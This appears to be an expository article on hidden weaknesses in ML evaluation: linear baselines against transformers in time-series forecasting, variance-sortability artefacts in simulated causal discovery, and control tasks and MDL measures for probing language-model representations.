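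Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce results in which every model received the same input length of 720 past steps. The errors below are averages over the four horizons. TimeBase is a linear model with a few hundred parameters, and iTransformer is a later transformer that applies attention across the series instead of across time.

| Dataset | TimeBase | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
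| ETTh2 | 0.347 | 0.344 | 0.392 |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.278 |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.233 |
| Electricity | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.165 |
| Traffic | 0.418 | 0.394 | 0.406 |

Good transformers have caught up with linear models but have a clear lead only on Traffic. PhaseFormer, a 2026 model that uses attention between different times of day, does even better on Traffic (0.386) and Electricity (0.160), though its designers ran this comparison themselves.

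Even the lead on Traffic doesn't require attention. In *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, Sun, Wu and Boning (2025) added a few nonlinear layers to a linear forecaster. Its error on Traffic at 96 steps was 0.348, close to iTransformer's 0.347, though iTransformer was ahead at longer horizons. Across seven datasets, the simple network had lower error than both iTransformer and DUET, another recent model, in 19 of 28 settings. Linear models do miss some achievable accuracy, but a simple nonlinear network can recover much of it.

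### What the evaluation hid

The length of the look-back window can matter more than the choice of model, and a fixed short window can make a complicated model look necessary. Ait Yahia and colleagues calculate that the average error of CycleNet-Linear, a linear forecaster, on Traffic falls from 0.486 to 0.406 when the window grows from 96 steps to 720, a bigger difference than any between the models in the table above. The steps are hourly, so 96 of them cover only four days, too short to contain the weekly cycle of traffic. Sun and colleagues give the example of a wave that repeats every 100 steps. A linear model with a window of 100 can predict it perfectly by copying the value from 100 steps ago, but with a window of 3, a nonlinear model might do better.

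Researchers also often chose the window length and other hyperparameters by looking at the test results. Sun and colleagues' simple network won 19 of 28 settings when they followed this practice, and 24 when they chose the window on separate validation data instead. With that change, iTransformer's error at 720 steps on ETTh1 rose from 0.516 to 0.733, while the simple network's stayed at 0.436. Some of the more complicated models' apparent strength therefore came from choosing the window using test results.

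Many projects also inherited a bug from Informer's code that discards the last incomplete batch of test data, so the score depends on the batch size. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of sixteen models in September 2026 and found that the code for six still dropped some of the test data by default.

Fixing all this would still leave only one average error per dataset and horizon. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* that such averages hide where a model fails. A model can lower its squared error by following noise more closely, while another that tracks the trend well scores worse because it ignores a few outliers. They recommend examining errors window by window and checking whether a forecast preserves trends and seasonal patterns. Transformers may have advantages of this kind that MSE misses, but a tie in MSE is not evidence that they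 do.

### A forecast from 120 numbers

How much do the data demand? Ait Yahia and colleagues approached this by restricting a linear map until it could do little except continue a daily cycle. On hourly data they fold a window of 720 hours into 30 days of 24 hours. To predict 3 p.m. tomorrow, the restricted map may use only the values at 3 p.m. on the past 30 days, and it must use the same weights for every hour of the day. If *x*<sub>d,k</sub> is the value at hour *k* of past day *d*, the forecast for future day *m* is

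$$\hat y_{m,k}=\sum_{d=1}^{30}A_{m,d}\,x_{d,k}.$$

A 96-hour forecast covers four days, so the matrix *A* has 4 × 30 = 120 weights, while the unrestricted map has 720 × 96 = 69,120. Both were fitted by regularised least squares, without training a network, and compared with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last day's values and has no parameters. On Exchange, which has no daily cycle, the naive forecast repeats the last value.

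| Dataset and horizon | Naive forecast | Restricted map | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.512 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.655 | 0.426 | 0.434 |
| ETTm2, 96 | 0.263 | 0.198 | 0.162 |
| Traffic, 96 | 1.217 | 0.393 | 0.385 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Exchange, 720 | 0.810 | 0.968 | 0.916 |

On ETTh1, a linear map with 120 parameters does as well as one with 69,120. Both also match PatchTST's published error of 0.375, though with a different window length. A good score on ETTh1 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more than a weighted average of recent days. Both maps far outperform the naive forecast, so they learn something useful. There is probably a little more to learn from this dataset, since Sun and colleagues' network reached 0.350.

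The restriction worsens results more on ETTm2, where values arrive every 15 minutes and the most recent ones are useful in themselves. On Traffic it worsens them by only 2%, so the restriction can't explain the transformers' lead there. That lead must come from something no linear map of a single series can do.

Ait Yahia and colleagues report that papers on these benchmarks almost never include a seasonal naive forecast. They recommend adding one to every results table, which takes very little work.

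### Why the last value is so hard to beat on Exchange

On Exchange, repeating the last value beats both of the fitted maps. A slowly wandering series has this effect because its past contains hardly any information about where it will go next. The simplest model of such a series is a random walk, in which each value equals the one before plus an unpredictable step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad \varepsilon\ \text{independent, with mean }0\text{ and variance }\sigma^2 .$$

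The value *h* steps ahead is today's value plus *h* future steps. Those steps average zero, so the best forecast is today's value, and its expected squared error is *h*σ². Now suppose a linear model puts weight *w*<sub>j</sub> on the value from *j* steps ago, with weights that sum to 1. Older values differ from today's by steps that have already happened, and any weight on them adds those steps back in as noise:

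$$\text{expected squared error}=h\sigma^2+\sigma^2\sum_{k\ge 1}\Big(\sum_{j\ge k}w_j\Big)^2 .$$

The second term is zero only if all the weight is on the last value. A model that learns its weights from limited data will almost never put all the weight there, because any finite random walk contains accidental trends and cycles that the model can fit. The simple forecast does better because it has no weights to learn, so it can't fit these accidental patterns.

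The formula also helps explain the shuffling test. A model that ignores the order of its inputs can't identify the latest value. If it instead predicts the average of a 96-step window, the second term is about 31.5σ². The first term averages 48.5σ² over horizons of 1 to 96 steps, so the total error is about 65% higher than from repeating the last value. FEDformer's error on Exchange was 83% higher than from repeating the last value.

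Newer designs can also do worse than simply repeating the last value. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained a small version of PatchTST that scored 0.096 on Exchange at 96 steps and 0.978 at 720, both worse than that baseline.

But real exchange rates are not exactly random walks, and some learned models have beaten the baseline that repeats the last value. In the original comparison by Zeng and colleagues, DLinear tied with this baseline at 96 steps and beat it at 720, with an error of 0.643 against 0.823. Sun and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each currency, with its own window length, and reached errors of 0.077 at 96 steps and 0.549 at 720. They apparently chose the window lengths using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should. They also consider the Exchange dataset too small and peculiar to be a reliable benchmark, which seems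 right given how much the ranking depends on how a linear model is fitted.

### Theory, and a look inside a forecasting transformer

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, proved a limit on what attention can do with one class of data. They assume that each value is a fixed weighted sum of the previous *p* values, with weights **ρ**, plus random noise of variance σ². The best linear forecaster then has an expected squared error of σ² for the next step, which no method can beat. A single layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax function, does strictly worse when it sees only *n* past values:

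$$\text{error of linear attention}\ \ge\ \sigma^2+\boldsymbol\rho^{\top}\Delta_n\,\boldsymbol\rho,\qquad \Delta_n\ \text{positive definite}.$$

This gap shrinks no faster than 1/*n*. The attention layer computes sums of products of three inputs, and these sums approach the right weighted sum only as the window gets long.

A transformer can't beat a linear model on such data, because the data are linear. The more interesting result is that it does worse. But the proof leaves out softmax and the feed-forward layers that a normal transformer has, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these may help. The proof also doesn't show whether datasets such as Traffic or ETTh1 resemble the data in the theorem.

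Yıldırım looked for evidence inside the network instead. Researchers think language models store more features than their activations have entries by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. If a forecasting transformer did this, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a larger dictionary should recover more of the hidden features and preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım trained SAEs on the feed-forward activations of the small PatchTST, replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and measured the change in forecast error. Making the dictionary eight times larger changed the error by only 0.214% on average. Multiplying the SAE's ten most active latents by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on the standardised scale.

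Yıldırım concludes that these benchmarks don't demand the rich representations that make transformers useful for language. The results fit that view, but they would look similar if the forecasts depended mostly on the attention layer and not on fine detail in this layer. The small network Yıldırım examined is also least convincing on Traffic, where the question is most interesting. It has one layer instead of three, and it roughly matches the published PatchTST on Weather and Electricity. On Traffic at 96 steps, however, its error is 0.390 against 0.367, and it lacks most of PatchTST's advantage over a linear map.

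## How could sorting variables by their variance recover a causal graph?

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables cause which. The answer is a graph without cycles, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. To verify an arrow, someone would have to change the cause and see whether the effect changes too, which is often expensive, unethical or impossible. Few real datasets come with a graph that researchers trust, so researchers mostly test algorithms on data they simulate from a graph they chose.

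Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that a very simple method can recover graphs planted in the usual way. It sorts the variables by their variance and then runs some ordinary regressions. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without cycles.)

### Variance builds up along the arrows

To simulate data, researchers usually draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise:

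$$X_j=\sum_{i\,\to\, j} w_{ij}X_i+N_j .$$

Reisach and colleagues drew weights with a random sign and a size between 0.5 and 2, and noise with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2. These settings are similar to common choices in the field.

If the noise is Gaussian and its variance differs between variables, you often can't tell from the data which way an arrow points. For instance, the chains X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and X₃ → X₂ → X₁ can produce the same distribution. Yet some newer algorithms came surprisingly close to the planted graph here. The best known is NOTEARS, which turns the search for a graph into a continuous optimisation problem.

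Take a single arrow from A to B, where A is B's only cause. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(B)=w^2\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(N_B).$$

B's variance comes partly from A and partly from B's own noise. It is always larger than A's if the weight's absolute value exceeds 1, as it does for two thirds of the weights, and it is often larger even when the weight is smaller. If A has no causes itself, the probability that B has the larger variance is more than 93%. Variance usually keeps growing along longer paths.

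Varsortability measures how well the order of the variances matches the causal order:

$$v=\frac{\text{directed paths that end at a higher variance than they start}}{\text{all directed paths}} .$$

A tie in variance counts as half, and paths of the same length between the same two variables count once. A varsortability of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0.5 means the variances are uninformative, and 0 means sorting by variance gives the order backwards. In the linear simulations by Reisach and colleagues, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

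This pattern is a side effect of drawing the weights independently. Other testbeds with planted answers, such as artificial activations built from known features, could contain similar unintended patterns.

### Sortnregress and its control

The baseline that exploits the pattern, sortnregress, has three steps:

1. Compute the variance of each variable and sort the variables from lowest to highest.
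2. Regress each variable on all those before it in the order, using the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. A standard criterion that trades fit against the number of coefficients decides how strict to be.
3. Draw an arrow for each coefficient that is not zero.

Its control, randomregress, does the same with the variables in random order, so any difference in their results must come from the variances. Reisach and colleagues compared the two on simulated ten-variable graphs, with 30 graphs in each band of varsortability.

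| Varsortability | Sortnregress compared with randomregress |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Significantly worse (p < 0.0001) |
| 0.33 to 0.66 | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| Above 0.66 | Significantly better (p < 0.0001) |

At a varsortability of 0.93, reported as typical of the experiments, sortnregress recovered the graph almost perfectly. Low values were so rare that even with weak edge weights, between 0.1 and 0.5, many highly sortable graphs had to be discarded to fill the lower bands.

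The pattern also appears when the effects are nonlinear. In that case, Reisach and colleagues skipped the regressions and drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance. They scored the result by structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. On the sparser of two sets of random graphs, sorting by variance averaged 7.7 errors, while random sorting averaged 27.9.

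### Do the algorithms use the variances too?

We would expect NOTEARS to follow the order of the variances, because it chooses the graph with the lowest total squared error. Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1. The graph A → B leaves an error of 1 for A, which has no cause in the graph, and 1 for B, for a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, for a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS chooses the correct graph, A → B.

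If A is instead recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The correct graph then leaves an error of 101 and the reversed one leaves 52, so picking the graph with the lower error gives the wrong direction just because the units changed. If both variables are standardised, meaning rescaled to variance 1, both graphs leave an error of 1.5, so squared error can't be used to choose between them.

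The experiments fit this explanation. On raw data, sortnregress did as well as NOTEARS and the similar algorithm GOLEM. On standardised data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse, although the graphs used to generate the data had not changed. Reisach and colleagues conjecture, more specifically, that the first few optimisation steps largely decide the directions of the edges.

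Not every algorithm has this dependence. PC, an older algorithm, looks for pairs of variables that become independent when others are held fixed, so the scale of the data shouldn't affect its results. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) also reports extremely high sortability by variance in unstandardised simulations. But of the algorithms it tested, only DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, performed differently on those simulations.

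*Composable Causality* (2026) reports results for both baselines on a time-series benchmark with a varsortability of 0.93. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 means a perfectly recovered graph. DYNOTEARS is a version of NOTEARS for time series.

| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sortnregress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Randomregress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The score of 0.82 is only 0.03 above that of a random order, shown in the last row. Without that row, 0.82 would look like a respectable score on a harder version of the benchmark. A random order presumably does so well because only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph join variables at the same moment, and the order in time determines the direction of the others.

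### What standardising leaves behind

Many researchers now standardise simulated data before testing on it, which removes the variances as a clue but not everything that produced them. Consider the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with both weights equal to 1 and noise of variance 1 for each variable. Each variable after the first is the previous one plus its own noise, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. All three directed paths (X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and X₁ to X₃) run from lower to higher variance, so sorting by variance recovers the correct causal order.

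Standardising makes all three variances 1. What survives is how well each variable can be predicted from the others, which statisticians call R²:

$$R^2_j=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_j-\text{best prediction of }X_j\text{ from all the others})}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)} .$$

The best prediction of X₁ is half of X₂, with an error variance of 0.5 compared with a total variance of 1. For X₂, it is the average of X₁ and X₃, with an error variance of 0.5 compared with a total of 2. For X₃, it is X₂, with an error variance of 1 compared with a total of 3.

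| Variable | Raw variance | Share explained by its direct cause | Share explained by both other variables (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X₂ | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| X₃ | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

R² increases along two of the three directed paths but decreases from X₂ to X₃. The shares of variance explained by direct causes would order the variables perfectly, but computing them requires knowing the graph. R² is a substitute that doesn't require the graph, but it puts X₂ and X₃ in the wrong order here because X₂ has a neighbour on each side while X₃ has only one.

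Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure as R²-sortability in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. It is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of the variance. Rescaling the variables doesn't change R²-sortability, so standardising them can't remove it.

An R²-sortability of two thirds isn't enough to recover this small chain. Sorting by R² gives the order X₁, X₃, X₂, and with plenty of data the regressions would produce the arrows X₁ → X₃, X₁ → X₂ and X₃ → X₂. Only X₁ → X₂ is right. But the end of a chain affects the score less as the chain grows, and the same calculation for ten variables gives an R²-sortability of 0.90.

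The effect can be stronger with random weights. Reisach and colleagues proved that R² tends to 1 along a lengthening chain if the logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero on average. The usual range of 0.5 to 2 meets this condition, with an average of about 0.16. Noise then makes up a smaller share of each successive variable, and after standardising, variables far down the chain are almost exact functions of their causes.

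They tested the matching baseline, R²-SortnRegress, on standardised data from graphs with 20 variables and about 40 arrows. On ordinary random graphs, it beat PC and did at least as well as FGES, another established algorithm, when R²-sortability was close to 1. On scale-free graphs, where a few variables have very many connections, it beat both except at the lowest levels of R²-sortability.

The 2021 paper by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald already described another clue that remains after standardising. In the three-variable chain, the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 to 0.82 in the causal direction. A rule that picks the direction in which such correlations tend to rise was right for 73% of simulated three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains, compared with 50% for guessing. The two directions should in principle be indistinguishable when the noise is Gaussian, and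 the rule works only because the simulations draw weights and noise in a predictable way.

### Guessing a graph with the right number of edges

*Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) proposes a negative control for judging how good a score such as a precision of 0.86 is. Without using the data, researchers draw a random graph with as many edges as the algorithm's graph, then score both graphs in the same way.

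If direction doesn't matter, the expected scores have simple formulas. Let *M* be the number of pairs of variables, *T* the number of pairs that the true graph joins, and *G* the number of pairs guessed. Each guess is right with probability *T*/*M*, so

$$\text{expected hits}=\frac{GT}{M},\qquad \text{expected precision}=\frac{T}{M},\qquad \text{expected recall}=\frac{G}{M}.$$

Precision is the share of guessed edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that were guessed. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If the true graph has 15 edges and the control guesses 20, it should get 20 × 15/45 = 6.7 right on average, for a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.44. The standard deviation is about 1.6, so an algorithm that got eight or nine right would not clearly have beaten the control.

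The control's precision depends only on how dense the true graph is, while its recall rises with every extra edge it guesses. Guessing an edge between all 45 pairs of variables gives a recall of 1 at the same precision of 0.33, and raises F1, which combines the two, from about 0.38 to 0.50. The precision of 0.86 is the median for random graphs with 7 edges in Petersen's example, where the true graph has five variables and 8 of the 10 possible edges.

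Petersen also ran PC on simulated ten-variable graphs with 400 observations each. Its average precision was 0.90 on graphs with 15 edges, against 0.33 for the control, and 0.85 on graphs with 30 edges, against 0.66 for the control. The second difference was not statistically significant, so only the first result is good evidence that PC found anything, even though the two precisions are similar.

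Comparing algorithms with random graphs can also change which one looks best. Petersen tested five algorithms on the Sachs data, a common real-world test that consists of measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in cells. Each algorithm was scored by how many edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn its graph into the accepted one. NOTEARS needed 22 changes and PC needed 23. But PC had drawn 24 edges and NOTEARS only 16, and a random graph needs more changes the more edges it has. Compared with random graphs that had the same number of edges, PC did better (p = 0.001, against 0.050 for NOTEARS). An empty graph needs only 20 changes, fewer than any of the five algorithms.

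Some researchers have since adopted the control. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, compare it with their new algorithm on ten-variable graphs, averaging over 1,000 simulations. On yes-or-no data from sparse random graphs, the algorithm's graphs needed 2.3 changes and the control's needed 16.9. On dense graphs, they needed 16.7 and 33.5. The sparse graphs have about ten edges, if the paper follows the usual convention, so an empty graph would need only about ten changes. This makes the empty graph a harder baseline than the random graph, and the algorithm comfortably beats it too.

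In *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk*, the statistician Vanessa Didelez (2025) objects to calling random guessing a negative control. Negative controls serve to detect bias, she argues, whereas random guessing tests whether an algorithm uses the data at all. More importantly, she warns that beating random graphs is only evidence of statistical fit, and that causal claims need a test under something like an intervention. Sortnregress, for example, would easily beat random graphs on the usual simulations. Since random guessing can't show whether an algorithm relies on the variances, a benchmark needs both random guessing and sortnregress as baselines.

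### When the order of the variances is real information

Sorting by variance is sometimes a legitimate way to find causal order. If each station on a production line adds its own error to the position of a part, the variance in millimetres grows from station to station, and sorting by it recovers the true order. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) suggests that researchers could treat sortability as an explicit assumption instead of an artefact to remove, and cites 2025 work by Lohse and Wahl as evidence that some real data are sortable. The paper also points out that researchers often know when each variable was measured, so it can be artificial to ask an algorithm to find the causal order without that knowledge.

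It is hard to know when the assumption holds. Units are often arbitrary, and the assumption can fail even when variables share a unit. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald describe a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

There is little evidence from real systems, and it suggests that they are much less sortable than simulated ones. On the Sachs data, the 2021 paper measured a varsortability of 0.57 and the 2023 paper 0.65, both in the range where sorting did no better than a random order. R²-sortability was higher, at 0.82, but R²-SortnRegress still averaged 48.1 errors in structural intervention distance, compared with 43.7 for PC, 52.6 for a random order and 53 for an empty graph. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship*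 (2026) reports low sortability of both kinds on graphs from bnlearn, a software package with networks from real applications.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald agree that algorithms should use the variances where they carry causal information. In those cases sortnregress is a legitimate method too, and a more complicated algorithm has to beat it to be worth using. One such algorithm, the method proposed in the bnlearn comparison, beat sorting by variance in three of four tests on simulated graphs with 500 variables, despite the graphs' high varsortability.

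## Does a probe's accuracy come from the network or from the probe?

When a probe predicts parts of speech from a network's activations with 97% accuracy, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to tag words during its own training. The probe is a classifier trained on the correct tags of hundreds of thousands of words, so it could learn most of the task from those labels and need little from the network except which word each activation belongs to.

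Probes can do well even on random vectors. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word a fixed random vector and trained a probe to predict the word's tag from it. On Wall Street Journal text, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, about the same as a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag (89.9%). The vectors contain no information about grammar, but each word has its own, so the probe can memorise which tag goes with which vector.

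### Probes on untrained networks

In a real network, the activation at a word also depends on the rest of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman compared trained LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word, with an untrained LSTM with random weights. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probe learned from. The table gives tagging accuracy in percent.

| Labelled sentences used | Most common tag of each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
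|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on all the labels, the untrained network scored within about three points of the best trained one. It also scored higher than every network they had trained to reproduce its input sentence, which suggests that probe accuracy doesn't simply measure how much grammar a network has learned.

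Word identity can explain this. An untrained LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours, so "run" has a different activation in "the run" than in "they run". With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise that "run" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. The gain from neighbouring words was larger on a task with 1,327 finer-grained tags, where the untrained network scored 85.4% and the lookup table 71.6%.

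Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, choosing among about 1,000 words. The untrained networks did better than all the trained ones, so the trained networks' lead in tagging can't come from making words easier to identify. The results with fewer labels also fit this explanation. With only 1% of the sentences, the probe has too few combinations to memorise, and the untrained network falls below the lookup table, while the best trained network loses only about two points.

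Researchers later used the same negative control on SAEs.

### Random tags for real words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags drawn more often, as in the real data.
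3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, to predict the random tags from the same activations.
5. Measure its accuracy on new sentences.

If *C*(*v*) is the tag drawn for word *v*, a sentence *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>T</sub> gets the labels *C*(*x*₁), …, *C*(*x*<sub>T</sub>). For instance:

| | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
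|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real tag** | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| **Random tag** | adverb | preposition | noun | adverb | verb |

"The" has the same random tag both times, so a probe can learn it. But no rule covers both "dog" and "cat", so the probe must memorise each word's tag separately. Apart from lucky guesses, it can only be right about words it saw in training.

Selectivity compares the two tasks:

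$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real tags}-\text{accuracy on the random tags}.$$

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of a layer of word embeddings (vectors that don't depend on context). These are the results for the first LSTM layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
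| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer of 1,000 units improves real tagging by 0.1 points and random tagging by 21.6, so the real task needs almost none of the extra capacity. Shrinking the layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on real tagging. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, didn't help, and a moderate amount made the probe with one hidden layer slightly less selective.

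A probe that only memorised one tag per word would get about 90% of the real tags right, so a score of 97.3% requires information about context. A selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from the network. The control shows that the probe can memorise words, much as a hypothesis-only classifier shows that a model could ignore the premise, but it doesn't measure how much the probe relies on memorisation when the real tags offer an easier pattern.

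Maximising selectivity can also mean missing information that the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang built another control for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned every distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the sentence's first word or to its last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Some of the 3.3-point difference in real-task accuracy may reflect grammatical structure that the simpler probe cannot extract.

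### Which ELMo layer is better at grammar?

Researchers had often found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained embeddings.

| Activations | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, selectivity | Hidden-layer probe, real tags | Hidden-layer probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
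| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are about as accurate on the second layer as on the untrained network. But the linear probe's accuracy on random tags is 75.7% for the untrained network and 65.2% for layer 2, so words are harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 must use properties that emerged in training. This is plausible, and it means that the first layer's small lead in accuracy could come from clearer word identities instead of a better encoding of grammar. Selectivity alone doesn't show which layer contains more grammatical information.

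### The network helps with random tags too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where the untrained network and the control task lead to different conclusions about a probe. They put 200 trainable vectors in front of GPT-2's input, kept the network's own weights fixed, and had it output a symbol for the tag, without attaching a classifier. The table compares this prompt probe with two ordinary ones.

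| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompt probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the trained network, it learns the random tags better than the other two probes, which makes it the least selective of the three.

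Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that a probe's accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone, because the tags are random and the network can't have learned them. But all three probes do much worse at random tags on the random network, so their accuracy also depends on the network.

The objection is right that control accuracy depends on both the probe and the network. The probe has to learn which tag goes with which word, which requires the network to make the words identifiable, and a trained GPT-2 does this far better than a random one. Control accuracy still works as a baseline for the same probe on the same activations, which is how selectivity uses it.

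The random network is not a clean test of the prompt probe either. The probe works by steering the network's own computation, and a random network has no useful computation to steer, as Li and colleagues suggest. The probe can memorise when the network works, as its 74.48% shows, so its 13.14% with the random network is not evidence of an inability to memorise.

Results also vary a lot between random networks, partly because some keep more of the trained network than others. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained embeddings, and a probe with a hidden layer learned 95.5% of the random tags from it. A similar probe learned only 45.71% from a GPT-2 with every weight reset.

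### Counting what the probe costs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that charges for the probe's own learning. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, but only Alice has the labels *y*₁, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already share a good probe, she needs very few:

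$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must somehow pay for that as well. In the variational code, Alice sends the weights first:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_\theta\big].$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that Bob and the sender agreed on in advance, and β describes the trained weights, including how precisely each one has to be set. The first term is the code length for the probe, which grows as β moves away from α. The second term is the code length for the labels once Bob has the probe. It is the average over β of *L*<sub>θ</sub>, the sum in the previous formula for a probe with weights θ.

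In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends a small first block of labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block, and so on:

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the number of labels sent after *i* of the *S* blocks, and θ<sub>i</sub> are the weights learned from them. If a few examples reveal the pattern, the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise each word, they stay expensive. This builds in what Zhang and Bowman found by cutting the number of labels.

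Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. These are the results for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

There are about 950,000 words, so the real tags take about 0.1 bits per word to encode on layer 1, and the random tags take about 0.54. Without a model, encoding each word's tag as one of 45 possibilities would take 5.5 bits.

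On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. That makes sense because the word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can change with context. But memorising the random tags takes many more bits, so the description length is still shorter for the real tags. This was true in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on this layer, whereas accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

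The variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable size by hand. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov also put random layers on top of ELMo's trained embeddings and got the following description lengths, in kilobits, for several tasks from another dataset.

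| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 |

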